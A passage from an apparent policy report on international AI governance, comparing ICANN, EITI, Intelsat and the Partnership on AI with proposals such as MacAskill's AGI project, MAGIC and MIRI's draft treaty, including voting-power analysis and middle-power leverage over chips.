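| Remove the whole board except the president | 4 of 5 | 1 |

Removing a single director chosen by one of the five bodies requires three quarters of that body to vote for it. If ICANN's nominating committee chose the director, removal goes to a vote across the community.

To reject a budget, one body must accept a petition within 21 days, then find a second body to support it within the next seven. ICANN then holds a public forum, after which each body has 21 days to decide. Silence counts as abstention, so a budget that three bodies oppose can survive if the other two don't respond. If the bodies use all the time allowed, the process takes at least seven weeks, not counting the forum.

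In June 2025 the body for ordinary users challenged ICANN's decision to postpone a review of its accountability and transparency. None of the other four bodies supported the challenge. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*, the country domain managers objected to it. They shared the concern about delays but thought ICANN should redesign its reviews before starting another.

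A year later the users' body tried to block a bylaw change that it thought would make such delays permanent. Wheeler (2026), in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, recorded that no second supporter had come forward by the deadline, which ended the process before any forum or vote. Nobody had petitioned against the coming year's budgets.

The community appears never to have removed a director or rejected a budget. It has used its power of approval, most recently in July 2026, when four bodies approved changes to fundamental bylaws and the governments' body abstained. The unused powers may still deter the board from outrageous decisions, but nobody can measure how much. Both failed petitions concerned reviews of ICANN itself. The community never formally debated them because they did not meet a threshold meant to prevent one group from capturing the process.

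ICANN handles deadlock more carefully. Its bylaws (2016) include principles for a "caretaker" budget, so that a rejected budget would not shut down the internet's naming system.

### The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

The best-known attempt to bring AI companies and civil society together is the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched in 2016. It promised companies and non-profits an equal role in its leadership, but gave governments no formal seats. One of its first independent directors was Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, still a non-profit, and is now at Anthropic. Rules that reserve seats for independent members therefore need to specify what happens when a member stops being independent.

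Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or persuade them to consult civil society systematically. It also disagreed with the Partnership's approach because it wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technology that enables mass surveillance. As a member, Access Now had no vote that could stop a company from selling a product.

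The Partnership has continued without it, and in 2023 published guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing large AI models safely. This guidance can help companies that want to behave well, but any company can ignore it without losing anything comparable to EITI membership.

The Frontier Model Forum does not include civil society. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies may admit such problems to one another more readily than to campaigners or regulators, and a quick warning can help every developer fix the same flaw. But the Forum cannot serve as an outside check on its members, because no one in it has a reason to object if they all prefer to keep a problem quiet.

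### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

In 2026 the United Nations began two processes on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and countries discuss it regularly at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which has 40 scientists from 37 countries.

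It first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the report found that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Ressa summed up its message as "the pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) adds that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot build, inspect or audit.

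El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. By November the new co-chairs were preparing the second Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The panel's fuller report is due in 2027.

Neither process can order a developer to open its records or delay a model, but the panel can give governments a shared set of facts that did not come from a company or a rival state. Its report described the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI as "embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

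Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like the panel lose authority if they neglect either scientific credibility or political legitimacy. The panel includes a finding only if its members broadly agree on it. This protects its reputation but could delay warnings about new dangers for which evidence is still thin.

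China's government also favours a central role for the UN, and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led report, calls for a UN-centred system with fairer representation for countries at different levels of development. It criticises export controls and "technological blockades" for making cooperation harder. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Most of the contributors came from Chinese companies, universities and public bodies, and very few from independent campaign groups. Such a system could give poorer countries more influence over the two AI powers but do little to help citizens check their own governments.

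### Do companies dominate these bodies?

Critics argue that companies get their way in multi-stakeholder bodies because they have more money, staff and technical knowledge, while civil society's presence makes the result look legitimate. Access Now's experience supports this, as does evidence from EITI, where governments have sometimes ignored auditors' recommendations despite serious irregularities. Civil society members do not always represent the public. A study in Chad, which López-Cazar and colleagues cite, found that they largely pursued their own interests.

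Defenders reply that companies and governments would have even more control if they met alone. A seat gives campaigners access to documents they would not otherwise see and a recognised right to ask questions. Defenders also argue that publishing payments makes corruption riskier for officials, and that working together can build the skills and trust needed for wider reform.

The defenders are right about bodies whose rules let civil society block decisions. Four civil society members on EITI's board can do this, however much money the companies have. When a body only publishes advice, a company can accept civil society's approval and disregard its objections, so the critics are right about those bodies. Even a veto does little good if its holders are afraid to use it. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space* argues that EITI needs stronger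 tools to protect the people who take part.

Lack of expertise is likely to be a bigger obstacle in AI than in mining. An accountant can compare two payment records without knowing the oil industry, but judging whether a safety test was good enough takes rare skills and access to the model. Civil society groups would need their own paid experts, perhaps funded, like evaluators, by a compulsory levy. Giving these groups questions they can answer without a machine learning specialist would also help.

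### What two-sided reporting on AI could compare

Two-sided reporting could provide such questions. A developer and a government agency would separately record the same dealings, and an auditor with security clearance would compare the two records. This proposal is inferred from the mining case, and the evidence from mining does not show that it would work for AI.

| Subject | Developer's record | Agency's record | What a mismatch might reveal |
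|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | Contracts and invoices | Entries in a register of AI use | A programme the agency left out |
| Models supplied | Versions delivered and safeguards removed | Approvals by named officials | A less restricted model that nobody authorised |
| Amount of use | Computing time billed | Computing time logged | Activity outside the official logs |
| Safety incidents | Reports sent | Reports received and answered | A warning that somebody buried |

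Suppose a developer bills an agency for 1,000 hours of computing time in a month, but the agency's logs account for only 700. The other 300 hours might be failed jobs, routine testing or an unrecorded surveillance project. An auditor who compared the bill with the logs would know to investigate those hours without having read any prompts.

In the other direction, a regulator could check the incidents a developer says it reported against the reports that arrived, or the models a developer says it submitted for testing against the testers' own list. Most details could stay secret. The multi-stakeholder body would receive the number and size of the unexplained gaps, and its civil society members could demand an investigation if the gaps grew. The reports would have to be monthly or quarterly, because figures as old as EITI's could describe models that are no longer in use.

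Matching records would show only that the agency and the developer agreed. If they colluded, both could leave out the same programme, and an agency that ran a model on its own chips would leave no computing bill. A separate report of computing time from the company that owns the data centre would make collusion harder, because the agency and the developer would need that company to stay silent too. This adds little protection if the developer owns the data centre, as some developers do.

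Reporting would probably have to be compulsory. Tang, Elfenbein and Pasipanodya (2025) found in *Self-regulation, corruption, and competitiveness in extractive industries* that transparent companies were at a disadvantage until disclosure rules became mandatory, and then gained a substantial advantage. An AI developer that voluntarily disclosed its records of government use could similarly lose contracts to a rival that did not. A law covering every supplier would remove that disadvantage and prevent an agency from escaping scrutiny by changing suppliers.

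## Voting power in an international AGI project

Several governments could jointly pay for AGI, own the resulting models and vote on how to use them. Most bodies that bring together governments, companies and civil society instead oversee things that others own. Supporters often call the joint project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, though RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind that label. Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network, is a closer precedent for voting. One member supplied most of the money and technology but needed other members' votes on important matters.

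### How Intelsat limited its largest member

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built Intelsat's satellites alone, because it had a large technical lead and was under little foreign pressure to share it. American officials chose a joint project to win a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, gain more influence in developing countries, and prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would probably have served only rich countries. They kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where they expected demands for one vote per country, and dealt with a small group of allies. The allies signed an interim agreement in August 1964, and Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969.

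The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member votes in proportion to its quota, the share of the costs it paid. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. Members had to try for unanimity. If they failed, a simple majority settled ordinary questions, so the United States could decide those by itself.

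Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, had a stricter rule. Supporters needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held, or 73.5% while the United States had 61%. The other members had only 39% between them, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. The United States also needed partners with at least 12.5%. Britain and France together had enough, but Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European member had to agree.

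If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for some decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan even if all of Europe objected. It had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

The 60-day rule partly addresses the worry that a committee of governments would be too slow to run a technical project. In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. But an AGI project might need a much shorter deadline, because at the fastest pace Davidson considers plausible, AI could advance as much in 60 days as it recently has in a year and a half.

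Small members also had rights that did not depend on their votes. COMSAT, the private American company that managed the system, had to give any representative on the governing committee the information they needed to do their job. Members could nominate technicians to help assess satellite designs. Such rights would be valuable in an AGI project because a government with 2% of the votes might still be the one to notice a problem.

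### How the United States lost its veto

Under the interim agreement, newcomers could hold at most 17% of the votes. Existing members' quotas shrank in proportion as they joined, so the US share could not fall below about 50.6%. In return for these favourable terms, the United States agreed to negotiate a permanent agreement later, when everyone expected its technical lead to be smaller.

The permanent agreement, signed in 1971 and in force from 1973, was much less favourable. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) sets out the new rules. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much their country invested, and the other governors shared any excess equally. An important decision could pass in either of two ways:

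- at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it, or
- all but three governors supported it, regardless of their votes.

With 40%, the United States could still prevent the others from reaching two thirds. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could now overrule it, so it needed three allies to block a decision. Each member's investment share depended on its use of the satellites, so the American share kept falling as other countries used them more. By 1996 it was 19%, still the largest, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

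### MacAskill's design

The philosopher William MacAskill modeled a detailed proposal on Intelsat in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He calls it unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong. His definition of AGI also requires that the AI do the work more cheaply than people can.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share sensitive intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, the most important chip maker, to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members.

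The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without permission. Equity shares would determine how profits and votes are divided.

| Holder | Equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear for non-members |
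| Later buyers, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A country would be in good standing if it did not train very large models without permission and did not attack members. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

### What each member's votes are worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by how often a member can change the result. A member is decisive in a winning combination of members if the combination would lose without it. Its index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

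In MacAskill's project, the United States holds 52% of the vote, so under simple majority it decides every outcome alone. The others cannot change the result even if they all vote together. The voting power index is therefore 100% for the United States and zero for everyone else.

The two-thirds rule gives some of the other groups real power. Suppose for simplicity that countries buy all the equity for sale, all equity carries votes, and each of the four groups votes as a bloc. Every winning combination then includes the United States, which can win with the other founders (52 + 15 = 67) or the later buyers (52 + 23 = 75), but not with only the countries in good standing (52 + 10 = 62).

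| Bloc | Share of votes | Index under simple majority | Index under two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 100% | 60% |
| Later buyers | 23% | 0% | 20% |
| Other founders | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The later buyers have 50% more votes than the other founders but no more power. The countries in good standing have 10% of the votes but no power, because their support never turns a losing combination into a winning one.

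The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic. Canada would probably side with the United States far more often than China would. The index also leaves out pressure outside the meeting. Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, so they might not feel free to vote as they wish.

### How the two-thirds rule could fail

The United States could reach two thirds of the votes by itself if companies bought much of the equity for sale. Companies would have no votes, so if they bought all 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The American share would then be 52/77, or 67.5%, just above two thirds, and the other members' voting power would fall back to zero.

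| Who holds voting equity | US share of votes | Further equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23% | 52% | 14.7% |
| Countries buy 5% and companies buy 18% | 63.4% | 2.7% |
| Companies buy all 23% | 67.5% | None |
| Companies buy all 23%, and the reserved 10% has no votes | 77.6% | None |

This could happen on the first day. The project would sell the 23% in stages, and if unsold equity carries no votes, the United States would start with the same 67.5%. Other countries would need to buy slightly more than 1% of the total equity to bring the U.S. share below two thirds. Even then, the United States would need the support of only one small ally to reach two thirds.

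In these cases, the only check on the United States would be the requirement that six founders agree. Even with two thirds of the votes, the United States would need the agreement of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block it. There are 93 winning combinations of founders. The United States is decisive in all of them, and each of the other founders is decisive in 35. That gives the United States an index of 25% and the others about 9% each, or 75% together. The other eight could not run the project on their own, because the United States would keep its veto.

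But this safeguard appears only in MacAskill's summary and table of proposals. The voting clause in his draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders. This may be an oversight, but a government that copied the draft could create a project in which one country decided everything. The draft also treats amendments as major decisions, so a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the treaty on its own.

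The best solution is to put the founders' agreement into the treaty. Intelsat's margin rule would also help, because its threshold rises with the largest member's share. If the United States had 67.5% of the votes, a major decision would require 80%, so it would still need votes from other members.

Intelsat also protected members from being outvoted on their most basic interests. Two thirds of the members, each with one vote, had to approve any change to its operating rules, and no change could make a member pay more without its consent. An AGI treaty could guarantee every founder the right to inspect the project and use its models. Otherwise the United States and five other founders could vote to exclude the remaining three, much as the two stronger rulers join against the weakest in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

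### Which decisions count as major

The draft treaty's list of major decisions is fairly long:

- choosing the company that develops the AI;
- limiting what values and loyalties developers may give it, for example by forbidding loyalty to one country or person;
- deploying a model, releasing its weights or giving a company the right to sell it;
- refusing a new member or deciding whether a non-member is in good standing;
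- enforcing the agreement or amending the treaty.

The decisions that need partners' approval include many of the most dangerous ones, but not starting a training run. The United States could order a much larger model by itself, provided it followed a safety policy that two thirds of the votes had approved. "Deploying" a model also might not cover private use before release. A government could then use the project's best model for months to plan strategy or write military software while its partners waited to vote on a public launch. Any use beyond safety testing should therefore count as deployment.

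The members might also disagree about whether a decision is major, and the draft does not say who would settle this. If an ordinary majority could, the United States could classify its own proposals as minor. Intelsat's permanent agreement let the chair of the board decide whether a question was important or procedural. Two thirds of the governors present could overrule the chair, with each governor having one vote.

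Requiring two thirds of the votes works well for releasing model weights, because the weights stay secret if the members cannot agree. But the United States would always have more than a third of the votes, so it could block any punishment for its own violations. MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards, including model weights split between the founders and off-switches in the data centres.

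### Why the United States gets a majority

MacAskill accepts American dominance because he thinks the United States would refuse to join otherwise. The country leads in AI, and would otherwise most likely develop AGI without giving anyone else a vote. An American majority would also allow quick decisions on routine matters. He admits that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

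MacAskill also expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely to become a dictatorship than any one of them. Each member would fear domination by the others and so demand safeguards. One elected leader might want to rule as a dictator, but it is much less likely that most would. This argument is convincing only if the other leaders can stop one who does want to. In his design, they could do so on major decisions, if the founders' test applied, but not on ordinary ones.

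The United States would have several reasons to join. Allies would share the costs. MacAskill estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Allies could also supply researchers and secure access to chips. American researchers who would not work for a purely national project might accept a joint one. If the United States refused, allies could withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets or start a rival project. MacAskill thinks these threats would not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little.

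Events in 2026 suggest that the US government does not yet see things this way. When it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, it also cut off allies. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that officials had not seriously considered the effect on them. In October the United States and 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, endorsed a joint initiative to use AI in science. The initiative aims to speed up discoveries, widen access to computing and find new ways to fund research, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). This cooperation is useful, but it does not give allies a vote on AGI.

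Allies should also be wary of accepting a weak position now in exchange for a better one later. This worked for Intelsat's European members because the American lead in satellites shrank. An AGI project could increase the American lead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence. MacAskill's draft postpones the permanent agreement until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might no longer need anything from the allies, so they would do better to write the final voting rules before the project trains its first model.

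Countries outside the founding group would have even less influence. They would receive profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But if every country qualified for the reserved equity, a country with 18% of the world's population, such as India, would get only about 0.9% of the equity, and a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. Countries that lost their good standing would lose all AI-related trade. If the United States had two thirds of the votes and there were no founders' test, it could make that decision alone.

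Countries excluded from the project may form their own organizations. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). MacAskill would address this by inviting China and others to buy equity in the project and vote. China would have to give up its own frontier training for a minority share in a project the United States could largely control, and it would probably refuse unless it thought it was losing the race.

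### A partnership without votes

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading AI and chip companies would pay for and build frontier AI together. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expects that the United States would consult the others but decide for itself, without giving allies a vote. He considers unanimous decisions, one vote per country and votes weighted by contributions, but thinks all three could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted.

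The allies' influence would come from their ability to complain and to leave. The American government would need their money, chips and researchers, so it would have to keep most of them reasonably satisfied. The allies would also have to know roughly when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, which would make it harder to hide a run from them.

The allies' threat to leave is strongest at the beginning. Belfield proposes putting the computing clusters in the United States, so once the allies had paid for the data centres and delivered the chips, they could not take them back. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Allies in an AI partnership could reduce this risk by paying in stages and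 receiving a working copy of each model before they funded the next.

Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which several allies share the costs and a private company leads the work. That programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns, which supports the worry about bureaucracy. Belfield suggests starting with a pilot project and adding money only if it succeeds. This would limit waste, but the pilot would have to keep up with private developers.

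Adding countries also gives spies more targets. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that its own security agencies could protect the clusters. He thinks a joint project would be somewhat less secure than a national one, but more secure than private companies are now. MacAskill's design is harder to protect because it puts half of the computing power outside the United States, to prevent the American government from simply taking over the project.

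### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a project with far more member countries. MAGIC would be a single, highly secure laboratory, the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of compute. The United States and China might lead the project together, and any country could join. Its international staff would start by building models no more capable than those already available, and would stop whenever they could not show that the next step was safe.

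| | MacAskill's project | Belfield's partnership | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members, by weighted vote | United States, after consultation | No voting rule set out |
| Who builds the AI | Hired companies | Companies and governments together | The laboratory's own staff |
| Where | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | United States | A neutral location |
| China's role | Invited as an ordinary member | Excluded | Possible joint leader |

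The proposal does not explain how members would vote. *Taking control* (2023), which develops the idea further, describes development going ahead once world leaders and AI experts have determined that it would be safe and beneficial. This leaves open whose judgement would prevail if the experts thought a model too dangerous but most governments wanted it anyway. If each country had one vote, small states could outvote both AI powers, the United States and China, giving them a good reason not to join. If those two each had a veto, both would have to approve every new model, but either could also block an investigation of its own conduct.

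Hausenloy and colleagues accept that open membership conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a carefully vetted group did the most advanced research. This would protect secrets better, but most members would then depend on that group to tell them what the laboratory had built, and a government with no one inside the laboratory would have little basis for deciding how to vote. Each bloc of countries could choose some of the vetted researchers and give them the right to report safety concerns to all members without revealing technical details.

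## Treaty coalitions and the leverage of middle powers

Governments in a treaty coalition would agree to limit the development of advanced AI and put pressure on anyone who carried on. Unlike the members of an international AGI project, who would build advanced AI together, they would not share a laboratory or model weights. Each would still have to be sure that the others had stopped.

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. Its 15 articles are meant to prevent superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the ban might have to last for decades, and admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

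### What the MIRI draft bans

The draft bans anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Smaller runs need no permission.

These limits are low. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the MIRI ceiling, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about four times the ceiling to train. Members would also have to use monitored buildings to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

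A fixed ceiling would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, after four years the largest permitted run would match one 81 times larger today, which is close to the Californian threshold. To prevent this, the draft also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Members would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

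The draft dates from November 2025, and one of its assumptions is now out of date. It called for a stop before anyone had trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because governments would then have to control how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones. In October 2026, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. A treaty signed now would probably need some of those extra controls, which the draft predicts would be more invasive.

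### How the council would decide

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term. The technical body would track chips, receive reports and keep a list of permitted training methods. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

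| Decision | Who must agree | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run between the two limits | US and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run does not start |
| Tighten a limit in an emergency | The technical body's head for 30 days, then both powers | The old limit returns |
| Inspect a suspected site | Both powers | No inspection takes place |
| Find that a member broke the treaty | Both powers | The council makes no finding |
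| Amend the treaty | Both powers | The text stays the same |

Consensus protects the ban if one of the two powers changes its mind, because neither could raise the ceiling, approve a risky training run or dismiss an inconvenient technical chief without the other's agreement. It also reassures each power that the other will not come to control the treaty's institutions.

Consensus does the most harm when the council votes on inspections. Any member may request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. If the council approves, the host has 24 hours to admit inspectors, and officials from other members may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Inspectors could therefore be inside a site in Kenya the next day. But if Chinese intelligence found signs of an undeclared data centre in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection by voting no. China could then raise a formal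 dispute, which would give the United States 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unconvincing, the case would go to the same council, where the United States could vote no again.

Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely largely on their own satellites, spies and informants. The technical body would have to pass on everything it learned to both of them. Members would agree not to hide sites from satellites and to offer asylum to people who reported violations. China would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding out about the data centre, but few good ways to respond. It could impose sanctions by itself or use the draft's "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes and are meant as a last resort. Other members would promise not to retaliate for a justified attack, but few governments would bomb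 a nuclear power on the basis of that promise.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft's inspections, has a better default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The same rule would suit AI, but it needs a larger council. If China accused the United States on a council of two, nobody could vote to block a frivolous request. Three additional members could block it. The draft already guards against harassment by allowing no more than 20 challenge inspections in a country each year.

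### Where two states could rule the rest

The draft does little to restrain the United States and China when they agree, much like the two strongest rulers in Acemoglu and colleagues' two-thirds case. An amendment binds every member as soon as the council adopts it. Other members may suggest amendments, but the council can ignore these suggestions. They may also attend a review conference every three years.

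The exceptions to the training ban are especially open to abuse. The technical body may allow larger training runs for safety tests, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe, unless a council member objects. Two powers that had chosen the head together could both use this clause to keep training powerful models while the ban held back everyone else. Other countries would struggle to notice this because they would see only part of the information the two powers received.

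Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can work without both powers, and that a small council can adapt quickly. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. These are good reasons to let the two powers tighten the rules quickly, but weaker reasons to let them loosen the rules as fast, since a mistaken delay in lifting a ban does less damage than a mistaken exception. The treaty could require, for example, two thirds of the other members to approve any exception or higher ceiling.

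Leaving the treaty would also be much harder for a small country than for the United States or China. A member must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving, and it remains exposed to protective actions afterwards. A small country would probably have to comply, whereas either power could keep its chips and dare the other to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as off-switches that would let each power disable the other's chips.

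### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The United States shows no sign of wanting such a treaty. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Middle powers have reasons to act anyway. Uppsala University (2026) describes a choice between adopting foreign AI, which makes a country dependent on whoever controls it, and limiting its use, which could leave the country behind economically and militarily. Europeans experienced that dependence in June, when the US export controls cut them off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), a press release from the European AI Forum, an industry group, called for an emergency summit within days. By mid-July, the US government had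 restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice in five weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Under one proposal, middle powers would sign a treaty among themselves and use their combined trade to press the superpowers to join. Members would accept limits and inspections similar to MIRI's. They would stop exporting AI chips and related software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country outside the treaty went past agreed danger points in its AI research, all members would tighten export controls together, then impose sanctions, an embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence.

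The treaty would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada would pass the economic test easily, but together they have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, or several countries as populous as Indonesia and Brazil. The population rule would give large developing countries a strong bargaining position, and they could reasonably ask for access to AI or a share of its profits in return for joining.

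One objection is that Washington could get members to leave one by one. It could offer Japan privileged access to the best models, threaten to withdraw military protection from South Korea, and put tariffs on German cars. Each government might want the treaty to succeed and still give in, hoping that the others would stay in.

Two features of the plan are meant to prevent this. First, no country has to impose penalties until the coalition is large enough to matter, so early signatories don't face a superpower alone. Second, all members then impose the same penalty at the same time, so Washington cannot single out whoever acted first, and any retaliation would be spread across the whole group. The plan's designers also expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, until each superpower sees that it could isolate the other by joining.

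This works better against threats than against bribes. Before the treaty took effect, Washington could still buy off the few governments needed to keep the coalition below 20%. Some members also matter far more than their size suggests. A coalition that lost the Netherlands would lose about 1% of world output but much of its power over the supply of chips.

### What would happen if the Netherlands withheld chip-making machines

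The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Suppose the Dutch government refused to license new machines for any factory that made AI chips for American companies.

Taiwan and South Korea, two middle powers where much of this manufacturing takes place, would lose business before any American developer ran short of chips. Their factories could keep using the machines they already had, but losing spare parts and visits from ASML's engineers would cause trouble sooner than a lack of new machines.

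American developers would also keep every chip they already owned. If deliveries fell by half after six months, a developer that started with 1 million chips and planned to add 100,000 a month would have 1.9 million at the end of the first year instead of 2.2 million, a shortfall of 14%. After two years it would have 2.5 million instead of 3.4 million, a shortfall of 26%. The embargo would slow the developer's growth without stopping its current work. If AI research was accelerating quickly, the plan could fail because the embargo would take too long to have much effect.

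The United States could retaliate immediately. ASML makes the light sources for these machines in California, so the US government could block their export and stop the company from building machines for anyone. ASML had sales of about €28 billion in 2024 and, by Scher and colleagues' figures, 44,000 employees. The United States could also cut Dutch businesses off from American AI and cloud computing, or question its own commitment to defend the Netherlands. ASML's customers would also have a strong reason to fund a rival machine, so a long embargo might permanently destroy the Dutch advantage.

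Threatening an embargo is therefore more useful than imposing one, and most useful while chip factories still depend on Dutch machines. Other members could make the threat more believable by promising to share the losses. If an embargo cost the Netherlands €10 billion a year and a coalition with 20% of world output split that cost in proportion to the size of each economy, the Dutch share would be little more than €500 million. This compensation fund would also make it more expensive for Washington to buy the Netherlands off. Taiwan and South Korea would need similar guarantees.

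### Helping the United States in return for access

Forethought recommends that middle powers bargain with the United States instead of forming a common front against it. American companies will probably develop superintelligence, but they could lose their lead to China, and the United States needs its allies' chips, diplomacy and armed forces to stay ahead. Middle powers should provide that help on condition that they keep access to frontier AI and new military technology.

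Access to American AI models might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates value in combination with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several American developers competed to sell similar models, prices would stay low and much of the gain would go to their foreign customers. Forethought suggests that middle powers strengthen their position by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, investing heavily in AI companies, and using AI so widely that the companies would lose a lot by cutting them off.

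These steps would give AI companies a reason to defend their foreign customers, but would give less of a reason to the US government, which imposed the June export controls. Forethought therefore wants middle powers to have an alternative supplier, and thinks China is the only realistic one. It says that if Washington refused them access, middle powers should be willing to send chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.

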